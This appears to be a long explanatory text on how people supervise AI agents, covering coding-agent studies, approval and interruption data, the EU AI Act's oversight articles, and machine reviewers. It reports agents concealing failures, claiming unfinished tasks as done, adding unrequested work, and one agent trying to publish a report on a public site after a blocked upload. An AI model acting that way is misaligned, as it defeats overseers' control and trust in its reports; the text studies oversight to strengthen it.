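Programmers were among the first people to supervise AI agents every day, so much of the evidence about the job comes from them. They put a lot of effort in before the agent starts and after it finishes, and less into watching it work. They also have to answer for code they did not write, and it isn't obvious how much of that responsibility a supervisor can fairly carry.

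### Sheridan's five functions become seven stages

In Sheridan's account, the supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues observed 19 experienced developers for about 40 minutes each to see how far this description still holds. The developers brought tasks from their own projects, such as fixing bugs in a trading system, and thought aloud while using their usual coding agents. Afterwards they drew diagrams of how they supervise the agents. Park and colleagues used the diagrams and recordings to rearrange Sheridan's five functions into seven stages.

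| Stage | What the developer does | Where it comes from in Sheridan's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Writes down the goal, the limits and what counts as success | Plan, together with the first round of Teach |
| Monitor | Reads the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes as they appear | Monitor |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | No separate function |
| Review | Inspects and tests the finished work | Part of Monitor |
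| Teach | Sends the agent a correction | Teach, after an intervention |
| Manual fix | Makes the correction by hand | Part of Intervene |
| Update assets | Writes lessons into files that the agent will read next time | Learn |

Writing the plan is also the first round of teaching, because the agent can act on the plan itself. The operator who taught Sheridan's mechanical arm to unscrew a nut had to decide what the arm should do and then translate that into positions, half turns and a test for resistance. A developer can give the agent a plan in ordinary language. As one participant put it, "the planning itself was the teaching." Many developers revised the plan several times before letting the agent start, often asking the agent or another AI to criticise it. Skipping the translation saves work, but translating probably exposed gaps in the plan, because an operator can't program a half turn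 without deciding which way to turn.

Waiting is a separate stage because developers clearly distinguished it from monitoring. Some used the time to direct other agents, which makes a fan-out above one possible, and one said he sometimes just watched YouTube. Supervisors also no longer keep everything they learn in memory. The pilot who noticed that the autopilot overshoots after a steep climb remembered it, whereas a developer can record a similar lesson in a file of standing instructions, where it also helps colleagues and later agents. But somebody has to keep the file up to date, because an outdated instruction could mislead an agent much as the old cruise altitude misled the flight computer.

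Park and colleagues also used the seven stages to sort developers' discussions on Reddit. In a sample of 30 threads, they marked 1,114 remarks about supervision, of which a third were about review and only 7 per cent about monitoring. These shares are only a rough guide, because the researchers picked threads that an AI model had identified as rich in such remarks, and people do not necessarily write most about what takes most of their time.

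The 19 developers saw Sheridan's scheme before they drew their diagrams, which may have led them to divide their work along similar lines. The study did not measure whether any way of supervising produced better code. It describes what experienced developers do, but the sessions were too short to show how they supervise a months-long project.

### What developers check, and what they skip

An earlier set of interviews gives a similar picture. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, talked to 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found four forms of oversight:

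- *A priori control* means configuring the agent before giving it a task, for example by listing things it may never delete.
- *Co-planning* means working out the approach with the agent and dividing the job into small pieces.
- *Real-time monitoring* means following the agent as it works and stepping in if necessary.
- *Post hoc review* means examining and correcting what it has produced.

Two of the four happen before the agent does any work on the task. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the questions partly shaped this result. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at the same company as the researchers.

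The developers said they rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never chose to look at an agent's reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this is because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. When developers did suspect trouble, it was often because a run had gone on unusually long. One developer found that correcting an agent mid-task rarely got it back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

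Most of the interviews concerned review, where developers took several shortcuts. Many trusted the agent's plan as a record of what it did and treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One explained that test results are easier to review than code. Another thought people could stop reading the code if they could guarantee that the tests captured everything the users wanted. That condition is very hard to meet, and meeting it would shift the supervisor's work from the code to the tests. The silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted all passed the automatic checks.

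Some developers skimmed method names and the agent's own summaries. Others trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well. One had released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". In signal detection terms, he may have had very little sensitivity, or ability to tell good code from bad, despite his effort. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, though agreement is weak reassurance if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

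Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone could fully check, rather than laziness. That seems fair for a prototype, and the developers did check more carefully when the stakes were higher. One let agents "run wild" on demonstrations, while another read and approved every line of code that other systems would depend on, because colleagues would expect him to know how it worked. But interviews cannot show how many defects the shortcuts let through.

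Repeated corrections also add to the work. An agent asked to fix one thing may change others, so some developers felt they had to review everything again after each attempt. Suppose a developer needs 2 minutes to write a correction and 8 to review the result, and each attempt has an even chance of success. Success then takes 20 minutes on average. Making the change by hand might take 10 minutes, plus 3 to check it, since people review their own changes faster. In this invented example the manual fix is quicker overall, even though writing the prompt takes a fifth as long as making the change. Fixing it by hand also gives the developer a little practice at a skill that supervision tends to erode.

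### From approving each action to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used records from Claude Code to compare newer and more experienced users. New users let the agent run without approving any individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 previous sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.

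Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one and has little reason to interrupt, but a user who no longer approves each action has to stop the agent after it has begun. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, users who make this change have moved from level 5 to about level 7, where the machine acts and then informs the person. Their job becomes harder in one respect, because they no longer get a prompt when there is a decision to make and have to work out for themselves when to interrupt.

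The figures come from the company that sells the product, and they have other possible explanations. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to delegate from the beginning. Anthropic points out that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may have changed the settings to suit preferences they already had. Users may also interrupt because they noticed an error or only because they changed their mind. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This figure covers a different group and counts per session instead of per turn, so it is consistent with the rise among experienced users.

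Separate data suggest that interruptions are less common. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns, depending on how they were working. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns, much less often than Anthropic had reported. Users corrected the agent after it had finished more often than they interrupted it, which fits the importance of review in both studies of developers. Even at Anthropic's higher rate, an experienced user interrupts about one turn in eleven. The user may be watching closely while the agent seldom goes wrong, or may only glance at it occasionally between other tasks.

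### What a supervisor has to know

A supervisor still has to know the process. Several of the developers on Reddit continued reading the code, or wrote the hardest parts themselves, to keep an accurate picture of how it worked. For the same reason, one periodically rewrote a risky function without the agent's help.

The supervisor also needs to know how the agent tends to behave. Developers in the two studies described agents that added work nobody had asked for, forgot an important technical decision hours after making it, or built on their own earlier assumptions in long sessions. One said it helped to have a sense of what an agent gets wrong and what it almost always gets right. But knowledge of the work may matter more than familiarity with agents. In the silent-defect experiment, better programmers found more defects, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. That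 experiment covered only review, and experience with agents could well be more useful in deciding what to delegate.

The supervisor's newest task is to put intentions into words. Developers wrote down what the agent should and should not do, which files it could change, and a test that would show the job was finished. One suggested the formula "done = this test passes and nothing outside file X changes". The operator of the cooling plant could have done the same on Friday evening by telling the agent to keep production within 5 per cent of its normal rate, and to call if the valve stayed more than 90 per cent open for an hour. That instruction would have settled whether the agent could slow production overnight.

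It is hard to know when an instruction is detailed enough, and at some point explaining the task takes longer than doing it. One developer told the researchers that he found himself specifying the programming language even when it seemed obvious. Another said that stating requirements coherently was like writing a story, which is difficult to do in the 15 seconds people give to a prompt.

Fixed automation requires a different kind of precision. The flight computers that Sarter and Woods studied rejected entries in the wrong format. This annoyed pilots, but they knew something was wrong. An agent accepts nearly any instruction and fills the gaps with guesses. A participant in Park and colleagues' study said these guesses became visible only at review. Pilots could also look up what a valid entry would do, but no manual lists the assumptions an agent will make about an incomplete request.

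### From programmers to control rooms

Neither study included a control room. Park and colleagues think their framework may extend to other delegated work, such as research, design and office tasks on a computer, but they say each stage would need adapting. In programming, unlike in an industrial process, a developer can usually examine an agent's code before anyone uses it and restore the old version if the new code is bad. When the cooling agent switches exchangers on Saturday morning, the water has already gone through the new one by the time the operator reads the report.

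Control room operators therefore have to rely less on review and more on monitoring. Waiting is also riskier, because the tank keeps warming while the operator is busy elsewhere. The interviewed developers could skip most monitoring by dividing the job into small pieces, but that may not be possible when events run at their own pace.

The developers also had more freedom than a licensed reactor operator. They chose their tasks and tools, and many could change the agent's instructions whenever they liked, while an operator works under procedures and may need permission to change a setting. Operators have training and simulators that most developers lack, so they might watch an agent more carefully. But the developers in these studies were experienced and technically skilled, and the researchers chose some of them because they were likely to understand an agent's limits. They still had trouble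 stating their intentions fully and following work they hadn't done themselves, so operators in control rooms will probably have the same trouble. The developers' shortcuts and interruption rates depend much more on the particular job, so an employer shouldn't use them to predict how operators will behave.

### Responsible for a decision, but unable to change it

In 1985 Woods described what he called a responsibility-authority double bind, in which a person remains responsible for a decision that a machine effectively makes. The user of his imagined machine consultant, who can only accept or override its answers, is in this position. The user will have to explain overriding good advice or failing to notice bad advice, but lacks the means to defend either choice on its merits.

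Woods saw two simple rules that people adopt to avoid a string of impossible judgements about the machine's answers. They can routinely reject the answers, which makes the machine useless, or they can accept every answer, which in effect gives up the responsibility they are supposed to hold.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that if people approve an agent's proposals as a formality, the agent in practice has more autonomy than company policy allows. The paper suggests measuring how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice wrong proposals planted by testers, who block them before they take effect. The planted proposals are probably the most informative measure, as they were in the test of permission prompts.

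The developers in the recent studies had more authority than Woods's user. They could revise the plan, question the agent and, as a last resort, write the code themselves. But one interviewed developer used an agent that another team had set up, and he did not choose the model or see how the team had configured it. He could reject any bad code the agent produced but could do little about the cause.

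The cooling plant's operator, who has ten minutes to answer the agent's request to cut production during a flood, may also have less authority than she appears to have. Her managers allow her to refuse, but to use that permission well, she needs time to check the river and the pump, and another way to keep the tank cool if she says no. Without that time and a backup, she will probably approve the request and hope the agent is right.

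### The moral crumple zone

The double bind describes a supervisor's position before the outcome of a decision is known. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is afterwards blamed for a failure despite having had limited control over the automated system involved. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

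One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A relief valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators took this to mean the valve was shut, and much of the early blame fell on them. Elish also discusses the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Popular accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, though automation had shaped both their skills and the situation they had to take over.

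These cases illustrate how blame can shift, but Elish chose them for that purpose, so they don't show how often it happens. Investigators can also resist shifting blame. After the collision over Überlingen, the BFU looked beyond the controller and traced the deeper causes to the air navigation company's staffing and to contradictory rules.

The term "crumple zone" can also be stretched to excuse people who did have control. The captain of Flight 006 could reasonably be called one while the autopilot was masking the problem, but not once his instruments showed it. The NTSB's finding against him was therefore harsh but not arbitrary.

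A fair test of blame is whether a competent person with the same time, information and training would probably have caught the error. In Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment, about 86 per cent of the testers approved a dangerous command. If developers at work did as badly, an employer who disciplined the one whose approved command deleted a database would be punishing a mistake that most of the others would also have made. The employer would have a much better case if nearly everyone would have caught the error.

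### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these questions into legal duties, divided between the *provider*, who develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, who uses it at work. The duties on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems, which include those for certain uses in areas such as employment, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. The cooling agent might, depending on what the plant did and whether the agent had a safety function.

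The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider must build the necessary measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

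The article then lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Evidence from earlier sections suggests how hard each of these tasks may be with an AI agent.

| What overseers must be able to do | Evidence on the difficulty |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | Agents behave differently from run to run, so an anomaly is hard to recognise |
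| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | Participants who knew that the automatic checks were incomplete still missed 61 per cent of silent defects |
| Interpret the output correctly | In one set of experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones |
| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Permission alone does not supply the time or knowledge to use it |
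| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | At least 100 driverless taxis in Wuhan stopped in the middle of the road |

The words "in a safe state" matter because stopping an agent does not stop the process. If the operator switched off the cooling agent, something would still have to cool the tank, so the provider might have to make the agent hand over to the fixed controller with sensible settings. Some products do not meet even the simpler standard of letting users stop the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that most let users stop them, but that some lacked fine-grained stop controls. Two agents that operate a web browser gave users no way to take part once a task had begun. These agents are not necessarily high-risk products, so the article may never apply to them.

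For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Deployers have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in it. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines that term. Requiring both competence and authority addresses the double bind, because an organisation that made an operator responsible for an agent but did not let her overrule it would be breaking the law.

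None of these duties applies yet. The rules for high-risk uses were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those in employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Articles 14 and 26.

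### Does the law ask for something people cannot do?

Critics say that rules of this kind require people to do a task they can't perform. The best-known version of this criticism comes from Ben Green, who reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded in 2021 that people were unable to provide the oversight those policies required, and that such policies can make faulty algorithms look acceptable. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims there is no evidence that oversight works. That is too strong, since the programmers in the silent-defect experiment removed about two defects in five, but oversight that misses the rest is not reliable enough to be the only safeguard.

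Defenders of the Act can reply that Article 14 mainly places a duty on designers. It requires the provider to supply a system that people can oversee effectively, and doesn't order the overseer to catch every anomaly. If ordinary, trained operators cannot tell when the cooling agent has gone wrong, the most natural conclusion is that the agent does not meet the requirement and its provider has to change it. On this reading, evidence that people miss such faults is a reason to reject the product rather than to blame the operator.

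The text supports this reply, but the provider controls only part of what makes oversight fail. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. They also doubt that courts and regulators can easily enforce a duty to make people aware of the bias. A provider can design a clear display for the cooling agent, but the company that owns the plants decides whether the operator watches one agent or six, and whether she also has paperwork. The duty in Article 26 to support overseers could be read to cover staffing, though the article sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee.

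The reply also depends on what "effectively" means, which the article does not quantify. An inspector can easily confirm that a system has a stop button and that its manual mentions automation bias. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily check, for example, whether overseers remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. If regulators accept the button and the manual as sufficient, the critics will have been largely right, because the law will have made someone responsible for the task without making it possible.

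Article 14 and Article 26 place their duties on companies, not on the individual overseer, but neither settles who is liable after an accident. Other laws, professional rules and employment contracts may still hold the operator to account. A record of how well people do the job would then help to show whether the operator was careless or the task was impossible. Suppose the plant's owners insert 20 bad proposals over a year, blocking each before it can take effect, and their operators catch 3. With so few trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate is wide, from about 3 to 38 per cent. Even so, the owners would know before any accident that their operators probably miss most bad proposals, and would find it hard to argue afterwards that the operator on duty should have caught the one that caused it.

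## What makes agents easier to supervise?

An employer whose operators miss most planted errors can train them better, or can change the agent and the way it presents its work. Designers have tried four approaches: showing the supervisor more of what the agent is doing, building machines that criticise a person's plan instead of supplying one, moving the supervisor's decisions to before or after the agent acts, and adding a second machine to check the first. Each approach has some evidence to support it, but also a drawback.

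### Seeing what an agent is doing, and changing it

Observability is how well a supervisor can see what an agent is doing, why, and what it will do next. Directability is how easily the supervisor can change the agent's course without taking over the whole task. Christoffersen and Woods made these two properties central to their advice on automation in 2002, and Klein and colleagues took them up in 2004. A supervisor needs both. Gaube and colleagues similarly write that overseers can intervene only if they understand that action is needed and have the control to take it. The captain of Flight 006 could have disconnected the autopilot at any time, but he didn't see that he needed to. People who use an agent that allows no input once a task has begun can't change its course, even if they see that they need to.

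A panel for the cooling agent could show three things that the thermometer does not. The first is the agent's current goal and its source, such as "saving electricity, as instructed on Friday", which would reveal an instruction that no longer matters. The second is any upcoming change, such as a switch of exchangers at six o'clock unless the flow recovers. The third is how close the agent is to its limits. If the valve is 70 per cent open and opening by another 2.5 percentage points an hour, it will be fully open in 12 hours, and the agent will no longer be able to compensate.

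Flight 006 illustrates how the last kind of display might help. At 10:13:10 the autopilot was holding the control wheel at about 20 degrees, and its limit was 22.9. An alarm set at 85 per cent of the limit would have sounded by then, 100 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot. He might have ignored it, since he also missed the bank on the instrument in front of him, but people can hear an alarm while looking at something else.

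Most of the evidence for observability shows people getting into trouble without some piece of information. Readers have to infer that a display would have helped. Direct tests of extra displays are less encouraging. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, the display of upcoming busy periods distracted its three users from drones in trouble. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed could read their agent's reasoning but never did.

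Mitchell and colleagues list what a supervisor would have to follow while an agent runs: its written reasoning, the tools it picks, the data it passes to them, its changing plans and the messages between its parts. This information arrives quickly, and some of it disappears before anyone has read it. A useful display has to leave out nearly all of it, so the designer has to decide in advance what the supervisor will need.

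An agent's account of itself is also weaker evidence than a measurement such as the position of a control wheel. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which an agent's written reasoning did not reflect what had driven its actions, and others in which agents' reports concealed failures. They suggest comparing an agent's summaries with the raw log of its actions, and giving it an impossible task, such as summarising a file deleted for the test, to see whether it admits that it can't do it. For the cooling plant, the panel should take the valve position and the choice of exchanger straight from the equipment and show them beside the agent's stated plan, so that the operator can see when the plan differs from what the equipment is doing.

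There is less evidence about directability, and some of it is discouraging. The operator might want to tell the agent to keep its plan but leave production alone. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers, some of whom found that such corrections to a coding agent could fail or disturb other parts of its work. A control for adjusting one part of the agent's work therefore helps only if the supervisor can predict how it will affect the rest.

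### Machines that criticise a plan

Most agents propose solutions for a person to evaluate, whereas a critiquing system evaluates the person's solution. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a report for the Canadian defence department, describes a program that receives the problem and the user's solution, which may be unfinished, and returns a critique. If the cooling operator planned to switch to the standby exchanger on Saturday, the system might warn that nobody has cleaned that exchanger for sixteen months.

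Irandoust says that critics can in principle solve two problems with expert systems. One is that expert systems are brittle in cases their designers did not provide for. The other is that users must accept or reject a solution they did not help work out and may not understand. Woods's imagined consultant had both problems.

Critics can evaluate a plan in two ways. A differential critic produces its own plan and compares the user's with it, so it needs as much knowledge as an expert system. An analytical critic checks the user's plan against the rules it has. It can be useful with very few rules, because it can detect that a plan relies on a dirty exchanger without having the correct plan.

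The best-known experiment tested technologists on a task done before blood transfusions, working out which antibodies in a patient's blood would attack the donor's cells from the pattern of its reactions with sample cells. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, gave one group of medical technologists a critiquing system for this task and another group no decision support. The group with the critic made significantly fewer wrong diagnoses over the four cases tested. If the critic had made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance fewer than five times in a million.

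Chance is therefore not a serious explanation for the result, but a designer would want to know more. The other group had no help at all, so the experiment shows that a critic is better than nothing, but not that it is better than a machine that supplies the answer. The result also combines all four cases, so it doesn't show how well people do with a critic on cases outside its competence.

A critic might do less harm than an expert system when a fault is unfamiliar. Suppose, as an invented example, that an operator working alone diagnoses 80 per cent of faults correctly. When a fault is covered by the critic's rules, the critic points out nine in ten of the operator's mistakes and the operator corrects them, so 98 per cent of the diagnoses are right. When a fault isn't covered, the critic misses every mistake and leads the operator to abandon one correct diagnosis in twenty, so 76 per cent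 are right. A second operator accepts every answer from an expert system that correctly diagnoses 98 per cent of the faults its rules cover and 20 per cent of the rest. The two operators do equally well on familiar faults, but on unfamiliar ones the first is right 76 per cent of the time and the second only 20 per cent.

The advantage comes entirely from the operator making a diagnosis before the machine responds. The pilots who drew their own routes in Layton and colleagues' experiment had a similar advantage. A critic should also help people keep their skills, because they still do the work.

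A critic's main drawback is that it saves little labour. It cannot run a plant over a weekend while the operator is at home. It also needs the user's plan in a form it can analyse, which may take extra typing. If it objects too often, users will learn to ignore it. Irandoust reports that people may accept criticism from a computer more easily than from a colleague, because it stays private, but that they can also see it as interference.

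An agent that does supply answers can keep some of the benefit. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, at least for important decisions. This guards against people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see, and leaves a record of how often person and machine disagreed. They acknowledge early evidence that users tend to dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. An agent can also criticise its instructions before it starts. On Friday evening, the cooling agent could point out that the operator has not said whether it may slow production. She could clarify this in a few seconds, but current coding agents seldom ask.

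### Approving plans and setting bounds

A supervisor who approves an agent's plan makes one decision before the work starts instead of dozens during it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of requests to take a single action, and takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely.

The figures don't prove this, because a plan contains many actions. Suppose a user objects to 3 per cent of individual steps and rejects any plan that contains at least one objectionable step. If the objections are independent, the chance of rejecting a plan with *n* steps is

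1 − 0.97ⁿ

For a plan with 16 steps, this comes to a rejection rate of 39 per cent. A user who examined each step no more carefully than a permission prompt could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures. Users may also have rejected some plans because of their own preferences rather than errors in the plan. The rate alone does not show whether users rejected the right plans, since somebody who rejected 39 per cent at random would have a sensitivity of zero. A convincing test would plant a serious flaw in some plans and count how often users found it, as the permission-prompt test did with commands.

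Approving plans probably does work better than approving single commands, for other reasons. People make fewer decisions, they can see how the steps fit together, and the agent has not yet done anything they would have to undo. But the agent may not follow the approved plan. A plan can also look sensible and rest on a false assumption, as when the planner overlooked the date of a log entry.

The supervisor can limit what the agent may do without asking, and then needs to approve only the steps that go beyond those limits. When there are fewer requests, each one is more worth reading. In the earlier example of a programmer who reads every command, one in 5,000 was dangerous and reading saved an average of 23 seconds per command. If a rule picks out 2 per cent of commands for approval, including 90 per cent of the dangerous ones, about one in 111 of the commands the programmer sees is dangerous.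 Reading each one then saves an average of 17 minutes.

The drawback is that one dangerous command in ten never reaches the programmer. If careful reading catches 80 per cent of those that do, the new arrangement catches 72 per cent of all dangerous commands. Someone who read all 5,000 with the same care would catch 80 per cent, but hardly anyone would do that. However, fewer interruptions alone will not make users read carefully. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

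Supervisors can also wait until the agent has finished a sensible unit of work and then review all the changes together, which Mitchell and colleagues call batch review. This makes conflicts between changes easier to see. Like any review after the fact, batch review suits unreleased code better than a running plant.

### Oversight before the agent acts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) turn these practices into a general theory in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They argue that stepping in after an agent does something wrong cannot be enough. Reviewing every action takes away the independence that made the agent worth using, while reviewing only overall patterns may reveal a harmful one only after the harm has happened. They conclude that supervisors should influence an agent mainly before it acts, through a written set of conditions called a normative agenda.

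An agenda has four kinds of content. For the cooling agent it might look like this:

| Part of the agenda | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Keep the tank between 38 and 42 degrees; save electricity where this does not conflict |
| Authorisation boundaries | Never switch off both exchangers; never cut production by more than 5 per cent |
| Considerations for cases that the rules don't settle | A spoiled batch matters far more than a high electricity bill |
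| Escalation triggers | Call the operator if the valve is more than 90 per cent open for an hour, or if the situation is unlike any in the log |

Baum and colleagues illustrate the theory with an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings, each time for a good reason, such as a clash with an existing appointment. After a week, most of the people it has turned away are students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader would object, but no single refusal reveals the pattern, and she never told the agent to give students priority because she had not thought she needed to. When she inspects the week's decisions, she sees the pattern and revises the agenda. The process repeats, and the agenda should improve each time.

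The approach fits Sheridan's five functions well, because it shifts effort from monitoring, which people do badly, to planning, teaching and learning. Baum and colleagues still allow for intervention, with escalation triggers that determine when the agent has to bring a person back in. They also argue that whoever sets the agenda must explain and justify it if harm follows, even if they aren't to blame. This seems fairer than blaming someone for missing one bad command among thousands, provided that whoever set the agenda could really choose what it contained.

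Baum and colleagues do not expect an agenda to anticipate every event, and they give two ways to deal with the gaps. The agent can call for help when it meets something new, and the supervisor can revise the agenda afterwards.

An agent can call for help with a new situation only if it recognises that the situation is new, and an agent at the edge of its competence may not. Baum and colleagues themselves cite a study by Kilov and colleagues in which language models did well on tidy ethical cases but struggled to pick out the morally relevant facts from among irrelevant details. The cooling agent could similarly miss a chemical spill upstream, which would appear as a few odd readings among hundreds of normal ones.

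Revising the agenda afterwards works well for common problems but hardly at all for rare ones. If a situation comes up every week, the supervisor will probably have a rule for it within a month. But suppose 100 kinds of unusual event could happen at a plant, each with a 1 per cent chance in a given year, so that about one happens each year. Even if the operator writes a perfect rule after each event, only about ten of the 100 kinds will have happened after ten years, and there will still be about 0.9 new ones a year. The operator also learns from each kind only after it has happened once, which is acceptable if the result is a declined meeting but perhaps not if it is a ruined batch.

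Operators can cover more unforeseen events by writing limits on effects instead of causes. For example, a rule that the agent must call an operator if it has changed more than two pieces of equipment in an hour applies during a flood, a spill or an event that nobody has imagined. But the rule helps only if the event leads the agent to make that many changes. Inspection can also miss problems, because it depends on accurate records. Baum and colleagues mention tests of working agents in which some reported finishing tasks that they had not finished.

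Baum and colleagues support the theory with philosophical argument and report no experiment testing it. They say that if nobody can build a high-risk agent so that people can oversee it in this way, its owners should postpone using it. This condition is demanding, and a plant manager would still have to decide how much uncertainty about rare events is too much.

### A machine that reviews the agent

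A machine reviewer is a separate automatic system that checks an agent's actions or output before or after they take effect. In August 2026 Anthropic began making one the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. It checks each action before the agent takes it and is meant to block those that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's systems. After a block, the agent usually tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

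In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. A person clicking through prompts could easily have missed it, because the agent was still trying to do what the user asked.

Anthropic also ran its reviewer on the dangerous commands it had planted among the permission prompts of 1,053 testers. The reviewer caught 937 of them, or 89 per cent, while the testers caught 143. The reviewer caught 800 commands that the testers missed, and the testers caught 6 that the reviewer missed.

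| | Tester caught it | Tester missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer caught it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer missed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of all the commands but only 6 of the 116 (about 5 per cent) that the reviewer missed. If the two checks had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of them. A gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred, so the two checks probably tended to fail on the same commands. Some commands may have looked more innocent than others to both people and the machine.

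The testers therefore added very little to the machine reviewer. Together they caught 943 commands, 6 more than the reviewer caught alone. If their checks had been independent, they would have caught about 953, still a small improvement because the testers caught so few commands of any kind.

For two checks in a row, the share of dangerous commands that gets past both is

*m* × *q*

where *m* is the share that the first check misses and *q* is the share of those that the second check also misses. In this test *m* was 0.11 and *q* was 0.95, so about 10 per cent of the commands got past both. A second copy of the same reviewer would probably add next to nothing. It would make nearly the same mistakes, so *q* would be close to 1. That is a redundant check. A different reviewer with the same 89 per cent catch rate and independent mistakes would reduce the number of missed commands from 116 to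 about 13.

It is therefore much more important for a second check to catch what the first one misses than to have a high overall catch rate. A simple rule that caught only 58 of the 1,053 commands would have a lower catch rate than the testers, but if all 58 were among the 116 that the reviewer missed, it would add nearly ten times as many catches as the testers did. Two checks are most likely to catch different commands if they use different evidence. A mechanical stop on a pump does not depend on the agent's commands, so a misleading command cannot defeat it. The cooling operator may know that a customer needs a delivery on Monday, which no log records.

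The 89 per cent figure may overstate how well the reviewer works. Anthropic does not report how often the reviewer blocked safe commands in this test, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. Gusto, a company that uses the product, found at least one block in about 10 per cent of its sessions. This suggests that the reviewer does not block everything, but it does not show how many of the blocks were right. The planted commands were also plainly dangerous, and dangerous commands in real use may be harder to catch.

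Anthropic also examined sessions from real work that its safety systems had already flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of the sessions with the machine reviewer. This supports the test result, but users were not randomly assigned to the two arrangements, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how common such harm is overall.

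### Who checks the reviewer?

Like the agent, the machine reviewer is hard to supervise. Its supervisor sees the commands it blocks, but when it lets a dangerous one through, the session looks like any other until somebody notices the damage.

Checking a random sample of the commands the reviewer approved is unlikely to reveal the dangerous ones it missed. If one command in 5,000 is dangerous and the reviewer misses 11 per cent of those, about one approved command in 45,000 is dangerous. A sample of 500 approved commands would have roughly a 1 per cent chance of including even one. Planting dangerous commands for the reviewer to check works much better, as long as nothing can run them. If it catches 89 of 100 planted commands, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its catch rate on commands of that kind is about 81 to 94 per cent.

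Mitchell and colleagues recommend testing human reviewers with planted errors too, but warn that monitoring how people review can become workplace surveillance and that employers may reuse the results to judge performance. These concerns do not apply to a machine reviewer, so its owners can test it as often as they like.

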